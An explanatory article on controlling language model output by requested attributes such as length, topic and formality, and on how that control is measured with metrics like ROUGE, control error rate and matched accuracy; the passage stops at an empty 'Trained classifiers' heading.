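# Controlling language model output by requested attributes: how reliable it is and how it is measured

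## What it means to control a model by attributes

Controllable text generation is the branch of natural language processing concerned with making language models produce text with particular properties. A user might want a summary of fifty words, a letter in a formal register, an explanation at the reading level of a ten-year-old, or a match report that concentrates on one player. Each of these properties is an attribute, and a request picks a value for it. The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts length under "content control" and reserves "attribute" for softer properties such as sentiment, style and topic. *MACSum* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a collection of human-written summaries, treats length, topic and level of detail all as attributes. The wider sense is more useful because the same questions apply to every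 property, namely whether the text came out as requested and whether the request made the difference.

### How a request changes the output

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step the model computes a probability for each token that could come next, given everything so far. A decoding procedure selects one and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. Write $x$ for the source, say a news article, and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ for the output, say its summary. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

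$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already on the page. A request adds a condition $c$, and the condition enters every factor:

$$p(y \mid x, c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, c)$$

*Neural Language Generation* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2020) defines conditional generation by this product and includes the source in the condition. The request shifts the token probabilities at each step. Because every token becomes context for the next one, a single early shift can change the rest of the text.

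Bayes' rule gives a second view of the same thing:

$$p(y \mid x, c) = p(y \mid x)\,\frac{p(c \mid x, y)}{p(c \mid x)}$$

Conditioning on an attribute reweights the outputs that the model would produce anyway. Each output's probability is multiplied by the fraction, which is the chance that the output satisfies the condition divided by the chance that outputs for this source satisfy it in general. If a quarter of the headlines that a model would write for an article are short, then under the condition "short" each of those becomes four times as probable and every long one drops to zero. If the fraction is 1 for every output, the request has no effect. Real models only approximate this reweighting.

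A request can be given to the model in four ways, all of which Liang and colleagues cover. Developers can train the model on texts that carry a marker, which is a token or short label in the input that states the attribute value. The early system CTRL did this with labels for domain and style. Developers can also guide the model during generation with a second model that scores possible continuations and raises the odds of those that fit, as the method FUDGE does. They can change the internal activations, the vectors of numbers that pass between the model's layers, as the method ActAdd does by adding another vector. Or the user can write the request as a plain instruction, which is how most people now use these systems.

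### One article under two requests

Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022), in *FAST*, trained BART, a small language model, to write headlines for news articles. The word "short" or "long" before each article marked the headline's length, with 55 characters as the dividing line. Short headlines were meant for phones and long ones for desktop screens. One test article concerns ShakeAlertLA, the city of Los Angeles's earthquake warning app. Residents who had felt an earthquake but received no warning wondered whether the app had failed. According to the article, it had not, because the app sends an alert only when Los Angeles County can expect shaking of at least level 4, and this earthquake reached level 2 or 3 there.

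When the requested length was "long", the model wrote the headline "Did Los Angeles' ShakeAlertLA smartphone app fail to provide earthquake early warning?" When it was "short", the model wrote "Did Los Angeles' ShakeAlertLA app fail to warn of earthquakes?" The headlines share their first four words, then the long one continues with "smartphone" and the short one with "app". They differ again after "fail to".

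Comparing them exactly requires an attribute metric, a function $f$ that assigns a text a number or a class for one attribute. For headline length, $f$ counts characters, including spaces, and gives 86 for the long headline and 62 for the short one. Other attributes have less obvious metrics. Zhang and colleagues measure topic by the share of requested keywords that appear in the summary, and specificity by a weighted count of verbs, nouns, numerals and all tokens, divided by the number of sentences. Some of these metrics track their attribute better than others. On the human-written news summaries in their test set, length clearly separates "short" from "long", with averages of 34 and 95 tokens. Specificity averages 4.67 where the writers were asked for a normal amount of detail and 4.82 where they were asked for a lot, so even a model that imitated them perfectly would show little difference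 between the two settings on this metric.

Responsiveness is how much $f$ changes when only the request changes, here 86 − 62 = 24 characters. Control error is the distance between the value wanted and the value produced. The model responded to the marker, but its short headline, at 62 characters, is still 7 over the limit. The size of the error depends on which value counts as the one wanted. If it is the length of a person's short headline for the same article, 34 characters, the error is 28. The control error rate that Zhang and colleagues use divides such a distance by the reference's value.

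A side effect is a change in an attribute that the user did not ask to change. *Controllable Abstractive Summarization* (Fan, Grangier and Auli, 2017) describes a summarizer trained with ten length markers. The source article in its example is about a plan to kill wild rabbits around Sydney. At length settings 2, 6 and 10, the summaries run to 37, 51 and 76 words, so length responds well. But the middle summary drops the poisoned carrots, which the shortest one mentions, and adds the summer rainfall that caused the surge in rabbits. A reader who moved the setting from 2 to 6 asked for more text and got a different selection of facts. A longer summary has to add something, but it does not have to omit a detail that the shorter one included.

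Fidelity is how well the output keeps the meaning and facts of the source. For example, "ShakeAlertLA app failed" would be well within the limit at 23 characters, but it would be false. Chai and colleagues' method, which trains on rebalanced data, produced "Did Los Angeles' ShakeAlertLA app fail? Not quite", which has 49 characters and includes the article's answer.

A model can score very well on any one of these measures while doing poorly on another. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), Chang, Schnabel and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to rewrite texts, and it returned the source text unchanged in 135 of 1,024 cases. These copies have complete fidelity and no side effects, but they show no control because the model made none of the requested changes.

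### Why one good output does not establish control

If an editor asks for a long headline and gets one with 86 characters, that doesn't yet show that the marker requesting a long headline had any effect. About 65 percent of the headlines in Chai and colleagues' training data are long, so a model without the marker would probably have written a long one too. To find out, the editor needs to compare the headline with one the model writes for the same article without the request, or with the opposite request.

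Fan and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for entities, meaning the people, places and organizations in a story. For 100 test articles, they requested each entity from the first three sentences, one at a time. The requested entity appeared in 61 percent of the summaries. A baseline summarizer that received no request mentioned the same entities 15 percent of the time, so the request accounts for most of the 61 percent, but not all of it. For entities from anywhere in the article, the figures were 34 percent with the request and 8 percent without. The model was responsive in both cases, since the request raised the rate about fourfold, but in the second case it still left out the requested entity about two-thirds of the time.

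Many systems pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so two outputs will differ even under identical requests. A fair comparison averages over many sources and several outputs for each. Chai and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts at each step (five in this case) and involves no randomness. The 24-character gap is therefore not due to random sampling, but it was measured on only one article.

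*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) borrows more precise terms from control theory, the engineering study of how inputs steer a system. A value is reachable from a given starting prompt if some request produces it. A model is controllable over a set of values if all of them are reachable from every starting prompt, though the paper's experiments required this for only 90 percent of starting prompts. A model is calibrated if its output has the requested value. A single good output shows only that one value is reachable from one starting prompt. Controllable models can still differ in calibration. With five examples in the prompt and five turns of dialogue, two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, could both reach the whole range of formality scores, but Qwen's outputs matched the requests more closely.

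### What a model learns from examples

To train a model on markers, developers collect sources, outputs and attribute values, then adjust the model to make each collected output more probable given its source and markers. As Gârbacea and Mei point out, conditional models put no hard constraints on the output. No step in the process checks a finished headline against the limit. The model relies only on patterns in the examples, including which attribute values usually accompany which sources.

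Chai and colleagues measured the strength of this link by training a classifier to guess from the article alone whether its headline was long or short. On unseen articles it was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for always guessing "long". Niche phrases such as "cartoonist's homepage" were associated with short headlines, and "usa today" with long ones. The article thus contains part of the information in the marker, so a model can do fairly well in training by inferring the headline's length from the article.

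The model complied with the length marker 89.6 percent of the time when the marker matched the length class of the article's original headline, and 64.1 percent of the time when it did not. These rates average 77 percent. A model that ignored the marker would average 50 percent, because it would write the same headline under both requests and satisfy exactly one of them. The marker therefore works, but it is less reliable when the requested length class differs from the original headline's, which is when a user has most reason to use it.

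The headline labels came from a rule, so the true $p(y \mid x, c)$ in the data assigns zero probability to a "short" headline above the limit. The misses are therefore failures to learn that distribution, and the model has few examples to learn from when a pairing of article and length is rare. A pairing that never occurs is a different problem, because $p(c \mid x)$ is zero and the fraction in Bayes' rule is undefined, so whatever the model does under that request is extrapolation.

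Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, describe a fault that perfect learning would leave in place. Ask a conditional model for a biography of a woman and it tends to produce a nurse or a yoga teacher; ask for a man and it tends to produce an architect or an attorney. Let $z$ stand for occupation, and leave out the source, since there is none:

$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_z p(y \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)$$

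The last term is the spread of occupations among the women, or the men, in the training texts. A model that matched those texts exactly would reproduce it exactly. Hu and Li propose to aim at another distribution, in which $do(c)$ means that someone sets the attribute from outside instead of observing it:

$$p(y \mid do(c)) = \sum_z p(y \mid c, z)\, p(z)$$

The occupations now come from the whole population, whichever gender the user requests. More data of the same kind would help with the headlines but not with the biographies.

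Plain instructions have the same problem. Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model from 2024, to change the reading difficulty and formality of texts. They measured error as the distance between the requested and produced points, with each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. The median error was 0.404 when the request moved both attributes in the same direction and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions, as in a request for text that is harder to read and less formal. Such text is possible under their metrics, since the difficulty score depends on syllables and sentence length and the formality score on parts of speech. Chang and colleagues think the model mirrors the usual association between the two attributes, but they did not trace this to particular training data.

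### ROUGE and Pearson correlation

Research on attribute control relies on two general-purpose statistics. The first, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004), compares a machine's summary with a human-written reference and counts the words and word sequences they share. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps. Recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the machine's text, precision is the share of the machine's words that appear in the reference, and F1 combines the two.

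The person's short headline for the earthquake story is "ShakeAlertLA Did Not Fail Its Duty". The model's headline, which is over the limit at 62 characters, has three of those six words, for a recall of 0.5, and ten words in total, for a precision of 0.3. Its F1 is 0.375. A second model in the same study produced "Did Los Angeles' earthquake early warning system fail?", which is within the limit at 54 characters but has a lower F1, 0.29, because it shares only two words with the person's headline.

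Average ROUGE scores barely reflect control. On a test set with human headlines of both lengths for every article, Chai and colleagues report a ROUGE-1 score, out of 100, of 32.1 for a model without markers and 32.6 for a model with them. Length does affect the F1 version of ROUGE, and Fan and colleagues note that it heavily penalizes a length mismatch with the reference, but the score combines the effect of length with that of everything else about the wording.

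Pearson correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely pairs of values fall on a straight line. Here, each pair is the requested value and the produced value for one output. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 means that there is no straight-line relation, and a negative correlation means that the produced value tends to fall as the requested value rises. Any rising line gives a correlation of 1, so a model that always wrote twice as many words as requested would score 1 even though every output was 100 percent too long.

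For that reason, Cheng and colleagues report both the correlation and the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the requested and actual scores. The error also has to be compared with a baseline. When they requested formality scores between 0 and 1 from a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the average error was about 0.25. Scores drawn at random would give an average error of about 0.33.

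## Measuring control against reference outputs

A formality score between 0 and 1 gives an experimenter a numerical target, but a request for a "short" summary or one about a particular politician does not. For such requests, researchers take a reference output, a text that a person wrote for the same source, and treat its value for the requested attribute as the correct one. This lets them score thousands of outputs automatically. However, a reference has many properties besides the requested one, and another person would have written a different text.

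### Reading the request off the reference

CNN/Daily Mail, a standard benchmark for news summarization, has one human summary per article, written without a request for a particular length or focus. Oracle control, so named because it gives the model information from the reference, is a way to test control on such data. The experimenter measures an attribute of the reference, gives the model that value as though a user had requested it, and checks whether the output is closer to the reference than output produced without the value.

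Fan and colleagues tested control of length, entities and style against reference summaries. Each of their ten length markers stood for a bin of summary lengths, with roughly the same number of training articles in each bin. At test time, they found the reference summary's bin, put its marker in front of the article, generated a summary and computed ROUGE against the same reference. The entity marker named someone or something in the reference, and the style marker named the outlet, CNN or the Daily Mail.

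| Value taken from the reference | ROUGE-1 | Gain over 37.73 | Gain over 37.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.73 | | |
| Style | 37.68 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Entity | 38.17 | +0.44 | +0.69 |
| Length | 39.16 | +1.43 | +1.68 |
| All of them | 39.61 | +1.88 | +2.13 |

The table has two columns of gains because the paper is inconsistent about its baseline. Its results table lists 37.73 for the model without control, but the gains in its text (0.2, 0.69, 1.68 and 2.2) fit a baseline of 37.48. The lower figure is the same model's score before Fan and colleagues tuned its minimum and maximum output length on validation data. Which comparison is fair depends on whether the controlled models also had those limits. The style marker shows no benefit against the higher baseline.

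Length has the largest effect on F1, partly because F1 penalizes a length mismatch. Suppose a reference summary has 50 words and a model writes 100, of which 30 match. Recall is 0.6, precision is 0.3 and F1 is 0.40. If a length marker makes the model write 50 words, of which only 22 match, F1 rises to 0.44 even though the summary contains less of the reference.

Fan and colleagues also tested their model without using any information from the individual references. They gave every article the same length and style markers, chosen on validation data, plus a random entity from its first three sentences. ROUGE-1 was 38.68, which is 1.20 points above the baseline of 37.48, so more than half of the 2.13-point gain is possible without the reference. They suggest that a model trained with markers no longer has to predict the length and can use more of its capacity for the content. On another dataset,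 DUC-2004, they measured recall within a fixed number of bytes, so a length mismatch has little effect on the score. A fixed length marker added only 0.1 to 0.3 points there.

The bigger limitation is that oracle control tests each article with only one attribute value, the one its reference has. A gain in ROUGE is therefore evidence that the model used the marker, but it doesn't measure how the output changes when the request changes.

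### When the request contains most of the answer

*CTRLsum* (He, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) puts keywords in front of the article to be summarized. For a training article, it selects the sentences that overlap most with the human summary, extracts the word sequences they share with that summary, and removes duplicates and common function words. This leaves most of the summary's content words. For new articles, a second model can predict the keywords from the text alone. In the oracle condition, the keywords come from the reference summary.

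On CNN/Daily Mail articles, a plain BART summarizer scored 44.24 on ROUGE-1. CTRLsum scored 45.65 with guessed keywords and 64.65 with oracle keywords. Switching from guessed to oracle keywords also raised ROUGE-1 from 46.9 to 56.1 on scientific papers and from 45.8 to 55.2 on patents. These gains are about five to ten times what Fan and colleagues got from all their markers combined.

Very little of that is control in any useful sense, because the keyword request contains far more information than the length request. A choice among ten equally common length bins carries $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, while a choice of 20 words from an article with 400 different words carries $\log_2 \binom{400}{20}$, or about 111 bits. A model could even reach such a score by repeating the keywords instead of writing a summary. If a reference has 50 words and the keyword list contains 25 of them, repeating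 the list gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67.

Entities account for a small part of the 19-point gap between guessed and oracle keywords. When He and colleagues supplied only the entities from the reference, ROUGE-1 was 48.75, which is 3.1 points higher than with guessed keywords. A user might well know which people a summary should mention, but the remaining 15.9 points come from words that hardly anyone could list without having already read a summary. He and colleagues rightly present the oracle score of 64.65 as a point of reference, not as a result about control.

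Human ratings support this. Crowd workers scored the news summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Average scores were the same with guessed and oracle keywords for factual consistency (4.6), fluency (4.1) and coherence (4.1), while relevance was 4.6 with guessed keywords and 4.7 with oracle keywords. Oracle keywords made the summaries far more similar to the reference without making them noticeably better. However, He et al. warn that non-expert ratings of summaries can be unreliable.

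A small oracle gain can also be misread as weak control. CTRLsum controls length by varying the number of keywords. Given the reference's length bucket, it scored 46.26, only 0.6 points more than with no length information, yet its output length followed the request with a correlation of 0.53. In the same paper, BART trained with Fan and colleagues' length markers scored 43.44 even with oracle values, lower than plain BART. Oracle lengths had helped an older and weaker summarizer much more.

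### Several human summaries of one source

A better test needs more than one reference per source, each written by a person in response to a request. Zhang and colleagues built MACSum for this purpose. It contains 8,333 summaries of 1,353 news articles and meeting transcripts, about six for each. A random generator set the requested length (short, normal or long), specificity (normal or high) and extractiveness (normal, high or full), which is the degree to which a summary reuses the wording of its source. Four annotators picked topics, and for meetings also speakers, then wrote a summary for each combination of attributes.

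Zhang and colleagues score a model in two ways. The control error rate compares an output $\hat y$ with the reference $y$ for the same request:

$$\mathrm{CER}(\hat y, y) = \frac{|f(\hat y) - f(y)|}{f(y) + \epsilon}$$

As before, $f$ is the attribute metric. The constant $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Control correlation compares two outputs, $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$, that the model writes under different values $v_1$ and $v_2$ of one attribute:

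$$\mathrm{CC}(\hat y_1, \hat y_2) = \frac{f(\hat y_1) - f(\hat y_2)}{d(v_1, v_2)}$$

The signed distance $d$ counts steps between values, so $d(\text{short}, \text{long}) = -2$ and $d(\text{high}, \text{normal}) = 1$. The "correlation" is actually a slope, in units of the attribute metric per step, and unlike Pearson's correlation it has no upper limit. For length, it is the number of extra tokens the model writes when the request goes up by one step.

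*Information-Theoretic Distillation for Reference-less Summarization* (2024) reuses the measure and states explicitly that both outputs must come from the same document, with every other attribute unchanged. Otherwise, a difference in length might come from a difference in topic. However, the paper's examples give $d$ the opposite sign, so under its formula as printed, a model that follows the request would score below zero. Anyone comparing figures across papers should check the sign first.

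A model that writes 60 words whether the request is "short" or "long" has a control correlation of (60 − 60)/(−2) = 0. If the references have 34 and 95 words, close to the averages in MACSum's news test set, its error rate is 26/34 = 0.76 for the short summary and 35/95 = 0.37 for the long one, which averages 0.57. The table compares this model with other invented ones.

| Behaviour | Words for "short" | Words for "long" | Control correlation | Mean error rate |
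|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the references | 34 | 95 | 30.5 | 0 |
| Always writes 60 words | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Always writes 34 words | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Responds, but writes 30 words too many | 64 | 125 | 30.5 | 0.60 |
| Exaggerates the difference | 20 | 120 | 50 | 0.34 |

The model that always writes 34 words, regardless of the request, has a lower error rate than the one that exaggerates, because each error is divided by the reference's value. Being 61 words short of a long reference gives an error of 0.64, while being 61 words over a short one would give 1.79. A model that can't follow the request can therefore reduce its average error by writing briefly. The model that adds 30 words to everything has the same slope as the people but the highest error in the table. So the slope, like Pearson correlation, misses a constant offset, and the error rate alone can't show whether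 a model's output changes with the request.

### How the trained models scored

Zhang and colleagues trained BART in several versions. One received no request. Another received it as text in front of the source, such as "Length: Long". A soft-prefix version received it as trained vectors, which the model gets as extra input at each layer, and a combined version received both. These are the results for news articles, with ROUGE on a 100-point scale:

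| News | Length CER | Length CC | Extractiveness CER | Extractiveness CC | Specificity CER | Specificity CC | Topic CER | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0 | 32.4 | 0 | 0.141 | 0 | 0.103 | 0 | 100 |
| No request | 0.486 | 0 | 1.177 | 0 | 0.490 | 0 | 0.345 | 29.0 |
| Text markers | 0.340 | 31.4 | 0.802 | 0.239 | 0.353 | 0.259 | 0.333 | 30.0 |
| Soft prefix | 0.475 | 4.7 | 1.111 | 0.055 | 0.466 | 0.105 | 0.471 | 26.1 |
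| Both | 0.373 | 25.2 | 1.136 | 0.133 | 0.370 | 0.191 | 0.358 | 28.8 |

And for meetings:

| Meetings | Length CER | Length CC | Extractiveness CER | Extractiveness CC | Specificity CER | Specificity CC | Topic CER | Speaker CER | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0 | 42.0 | 0 | 0.088 | 0 | 1.610 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| No request | 0.690 | 0 | 0.544 | 0 | 0.652 | 0 | 0.612 | 0.236 | 33.1 |
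| Text markers | 0.577 | 12.6 | 0.504 | 0.067 | 0.526 | 1.563 | 0.466 | 0.216 | 32.6 |
| Soft prefix | 0.600 | −0.8 | 0.493 | 0.020 | 0.579 | 0.525 | 0.542 | 0.222 | 30.3 |
| Both | 0.688 | −2.0 | 0.511 | 0.015 | 0.643 | 0.420 | 0.559 | 0.237 | 30.1 |

Text markers perform best on most measures. For news, they give a length slope of 31.4 tokens per step, close to the human slope of 32.4. For meetings, their slope is less than a third of the human one, and the slope with a soft prefix is slightly negative, so requests for longer summaries produced marginally shorter ones. ROUGE-1 reflects almost none of this, as text markers raise it by one point for news and lower it by half a point for meetings. The tables also don't measure side effects, which Zhang and colleagues studied separately by changing one attribute at a time.

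Raw error rates from different datasets are not directly comparable. On extractiveness, the text-marker model has a lower error in meetings (0.504) than in news (0.802), but so does the model without a request (0.544 against 1.177). Relative to that baseline, the markers remove 32 percent of the error in news and only 7 percent in meetings. Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing the raw figures because the scales differ, and the formula suggests one reason why. An output that falls below the reference can never have an error above 1, but one that exceeds a reference value near zero can have an error of 5 or 10, and a few such cases can dominate an average.

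A higher control correlation is not always better, because a model can change an attribute more than human annotators do. In news, the text-marker model changes extractiveness 1.7 times as much per step as the annotators did, and specificity 2.5 times as much. The specificity result may be due to the metric, which gives the annotators' own "normal" and "high" summaries nearly the same score. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat closeness to the human value as the goal. However, a model can match that value on average while its individual summaries remain far from their references. The soft-prefix model's control correlation for specificity is 0.105, almost exactly the human 0.103, but its error rate of 0.466 is hardly better than the 0.490 of a model that received no request.

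The news results provide almost no evidence of topic control. The error rate is 0.333 with text markers and 0.345 without any request. Candidate topics came from the article's own top keywords, which a general summary is likely to contain anyway. The request makes more difference for the meeting transcripts, which are more than three times as long and cover more subjects. There, it reduces the error rate from 0.612 to 0.466.

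The topic metric also misses summaries that cover a topic without naming it, as one of Zhang and colleagues' own examples shows. Asked for a summary about education, the annotator described how ISIS reopened the University of Mosul with a changed curriculum, but never used the word "education". The model wrote two disjointed sentences, one of which says that the Taliban forbids "all girls' education". Because the score depends on the keyword, the annotator's summary scores 0 and the model's scores 1. This leaves only $\epsilon$ in the denominator of the error rate, so if $\epsilon$ were 0.01, this single summary would count as an error of 100.

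### How good a target is the reference?

The human references have an error of 0 in both tables only because Zhang and colleagues compared each reference with itself. Nobody wrote a second summary for the same request, so we cannot tell whether the best model's length error of 0.34 is far from the error another person's summary would have.

An individual reference summary can be a poor guide to what its label means, because annotators may interpret the labels loosely. Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Iterative Controllable Summarization with Large Language Models*, measured the length of the news summaries in MACSum's training set as a percentage of the source's length. "Short" summaries range from 0.7 to 15 percent, "normal" ones from 0.5 to 48.6 percent and "long" ones from 1.5 to 39.8 percent. The averages are in the expected order, at 4.8, 6.9 and 13.9 percent, but the ranges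 overlap heavily.

Two evaluators also checked whether summaries followed their requests, using 30 per system from each domain. For news, they accepted the topic in 83 percent of the human references and 67 percent of the text-marker model's summaries, a difference of about five summaries out of 30. The references failed about one time in six on topic, and somewhat more often on extractiveness and specificity, so some of what counts as model error is a difference from a reference that did not follow the request. The evaluators did not see summaries from the model without a request, so their judgments cannot show whether the topic marker had any effect.

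Ryu and colleagues concluded that the labels were too vague and replaced them with numbers. A "short" summary now had to be within five percentage points of 7.5 percent of the source's length, and a "long" one within five points of 32.5 percent. Models had up to 20 attempts. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, missed the required length on every attempt in 70 percent of cases and succeeded on the first attempt in the rest. These targets are clear, but they no longer describe what the annotators did, since human "long" summaries of news average less than half of 32.5 percent.

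For topic, Ryu and colleagues compared embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of words, instead of matching keywords. This would give the annotator's summary about Mosul some credit. However, they set the pass mark at 74.0, which is below the 74.8 scored by the least similar human news summary in the training set. GPT-4o failed in only 0.38 percent of cases, but with a pass mark that low, the figure means little unless we know how often summaries would pass without any topic request.

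### Paired references in translation

Translation offers a cleaner comparison, because some languages require a choice between formal and informal address that English does not. "Could you provide your first name please?" can become "Könntest du bitte deinen Vornamen angeben?" in informal German or "Könnten Sie bitte Ihren Vornamen angeben?" in formal German. The two translations have the same meaning and differ only in the verb form, the pronoun and the possessive.

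Nădejde, Currey and colleagues (2022), in *CoCoA-MT*, collected pairs of formal and informal reference translations from English into French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese and Spanish. *FAME-MT Dataset* (2024) describes the collection as also including Dutch and Portuguese. Professional translators wrote the formal version from scratch, then edited it into an informal one with as few changes as possible. They also marked the phrases that make each version formal or informal. The pairs are contrastive references, meaning that the two versions should differ only in the attribute being measured, which here is formality.

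The marks are necessary because ordinary similarity scores barely distinguish formal from informal wording. Nădejde and colleagues scored the informal references against the formal ones using BLEU, the usual measure of word-sequence overlap in translation, and got between 74.6 and 81.1 points out of 100. A system that used the wrong register throughout could therefore still get an excellent score.

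Their alternative, matched accuracy, works on the marked phrases. An output counts as formal if it contains at least one phrase marked in the formal reference and none marked in the informal reference. It counts as informal if the reverse is true. All other outputs drop out of the calculation. If $n_F$ and $n_I$ are the numbers of formal and informal outputs after a request for formal translations, the score is

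$$\text{M-Acc}(F) = \frac{n_F}{n_F + n_I}$$

Suppose a system is asked to translate 100 sentences formally, and 60 of the translations count as formal, 10 as informal and 30 as neither. Matched accuracy leaves out the 30, so it is 60/70, or 86 percent. If the labels are right, the true share of formal translations could be anywhere from 60 to 90 percent, depending on how many of the 30 are actually formal.

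Because each register has a reference, the score of a system that ignores the request is known in advance. The system gives the same output under both requests, so every labelled output is right for one request and wrong for the other. *Controlling Translation Formality Using Pre-trained Multilingual Language Models* (Rippeth, Agrawal and Carpuat, 2022) shows that the accuracies of such a system average exactly 50 percent, whichever register it produces more often. MACSum's error rates have no such fixed point, so the topic figures can be interpreted only by comparison with those of the model without a request.

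The average matters because a score for one register can be misleading. Nădejde and colleagues trained translation systems with a formality marker on chat and telephone conversations, then tested them on customer-service calls, which were not part of that training data. The French system scored 98.3 percent for formal requests, but the French baseline was formal 100 percent of the time without a marker. For informal requests, the trained system scored only 13.4 percent. Its average was 55.8 percent, only slightly above what a system would get by ignoring the marker. Across the six languages, accuracy on these calls averaged 91.4 percent for formal requests and 53.8 percent for informal ones. On the kinds of conversation used in training, the averages were 84.1 and 79.5 percent.

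To check matched accuracy, Nădejde and colleagues had translators label the output of two commercial systems. When the metric's phrase rule assigned a label, it agreed with the translators 90 percent of the time on average, but it found only 64 percent of the outputs they considered formal or informal. It worked best for German and worst for Japanese, where 30 percent of its labels were wrong and it missed half of the formal or informal outputs. Part of the reason is that a Japanese word can be written in different scripts, so, as Rippeth and colleagues point out, a correct phrase may not match the reference character for character. *Towards better evaluation for Formality-Controlled English-Japanese Machine Translation* (Marrese-Taylor, Wang and Matsuo, 2023) instead proposes a classifier that sorts Japanese text into formal, polite and informal.

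The outputs that matched accuracy leaves out are not a random sample. A translation that switches between the formal and informal "you" matches both references and gets no label, although a customer would probably find it worse than one that is consistently too casual. For Japanese, the translators put 20 to 24 percent of the commercial systems' outputs in a category for inconsistent or wrongly missing formality. All of these should count as failures, but matched accuracy mostly leaves them out.

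Outputs that the metric cannot score matter more with newer systems, because accuracy on the rest is now so high. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) tested Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, in eight languages. With a plain instruction to use one register or the other, its accuracy averaged 95.0 percent. In a related condition, where the prompt described a social situation, the share of outputs the metric could score ranged from 81 percent in Dutch to 39 percent in Japanese. A model could raise its accuracy by avoiding direct address whenever the choice of register was difficult.

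MT-GenEval, a similar benchmark for grammatical gender, is even easier to pass with bad output. Its official measure accepts any translation that contains no word of the wrong gender. Merx and colleagues found that an empty output scores 100 percent and that the untranslated English source scores at least 90.7 percent in every language. They added a stricter measure that also requires a word of the correct gender. On sentences that already contain a clue to the gender, Gemma's average without extra instructions was 72.8 percent on the official measure and 59.2 percent on the stricter one.

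A system can score high on matched accuracy and still produce unusable translations. Rippeth and colleagues fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model, only on the small set of contrastive pairs. In German, it reached 98 percent matched accuracy, averaged over both registers, but its BLEU score was 7.6 and the translations often contained words from the wrong language. When they trained the model on a larger, automatically labelled set before the contrastive pairs, accuracy was still 98 percent, but BLEU was 36.5.

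Merx and colleagues also found a case where the reference was arguably the wrong target. One of their prompts for formal output described a public discussion forum where two people had just met, without naming a register. In German, only 7.4 percent of the scored translations were formal, compared with 100 percent when the prompt asked for formality outright. In Hindi, the forum prompt produced 89.8 percent. Germans generally address strangers online informally, so the informal translations were probably appropriate, but they counted as errors against the formal reference. When Merx and colleagues changed the setting to a professional conference, between 77.5 and 100 percent of the translations were formal, depending on the language.

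## Measuring control without reference outputs

A user who asks for a slightly angrier letter of complaint has no reference output, and hundreds of different letters would satisfy the request. Evaluators can instead measure the attribute in the output and compare it with the requested value. This avoids treating one person's wording as the correct answer, but its accuracy depends on the attribute metric. Researchers use metrics ranging from word counts to human ratings, and any of them can give a precise measurement of something other than what the user wanted.

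### Counting rules and readability formulas

A counting rule gives the same answer every time, and anyone can check it. Chang and colleagues used rules for all four of their attributes because an apparent failure of control under a learned metric might be a measurement error. Even a word count involves decisions, such as whether to include the opening phrases that chat models often add, like "Sure, here's". Chang and colleagues removed these before scoring. A later section covers length deviation and length scores, which build on counts like these.

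Counts mislead when they are used to measure something harder to define. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measured conciseness by the number of words, so an answer that leaves out half of the content is scored as very concise. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) breaks broad requests into narrower ones. For redundancy, the broadest request is for more of it, a narrower one is for an immediate paraphrase, and the narrowest is for the characters "(i.e.,". A program can check for those characters with certainty, but "the cat (i.e., Tuesday)" would pass without containing a paraphrase. The paper also warns that success with a broad request does not guarantee success with a narrow one.

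Readability formulas combine several counts. The Flesch–Kincaid grade, which Chang and colleagues used for reading difficulty, estimates the US school grade that a text suits:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

According to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), most traditional readability formulas rely on features like syllables and sentence length. For example, the Flesch-Kincaid formula gives a 20-word sentence with 30 syllables a grade of 9.9. Putting a full stop in the middle lowers the grade to 6.0, even if the two halves make no sense on their own, and shuffling the words doesn't change the grade. On most of these formulas a higher score means a harder text, but on Flesch Reading Ease it means an easier one.

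*Readability Reconsidered* (2025) compared many readability metrics with human judgments on five datasets. It used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and reflects how often two rankings put a pair of texts in the same order. The best metrics were language models, which scored up to 0.73 and beat the traditional formulas by up to 0.24. But a model built to rate readability did worse than the traditional formulas, with an average rank of 21.0 among the metrics, compared with 8.6 for the best formula. A related model that rates professionalism matched human judgments of readability better than the readability model did, so a metric's name doesn't reliably indicate what it measures.

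### Trained classifiers

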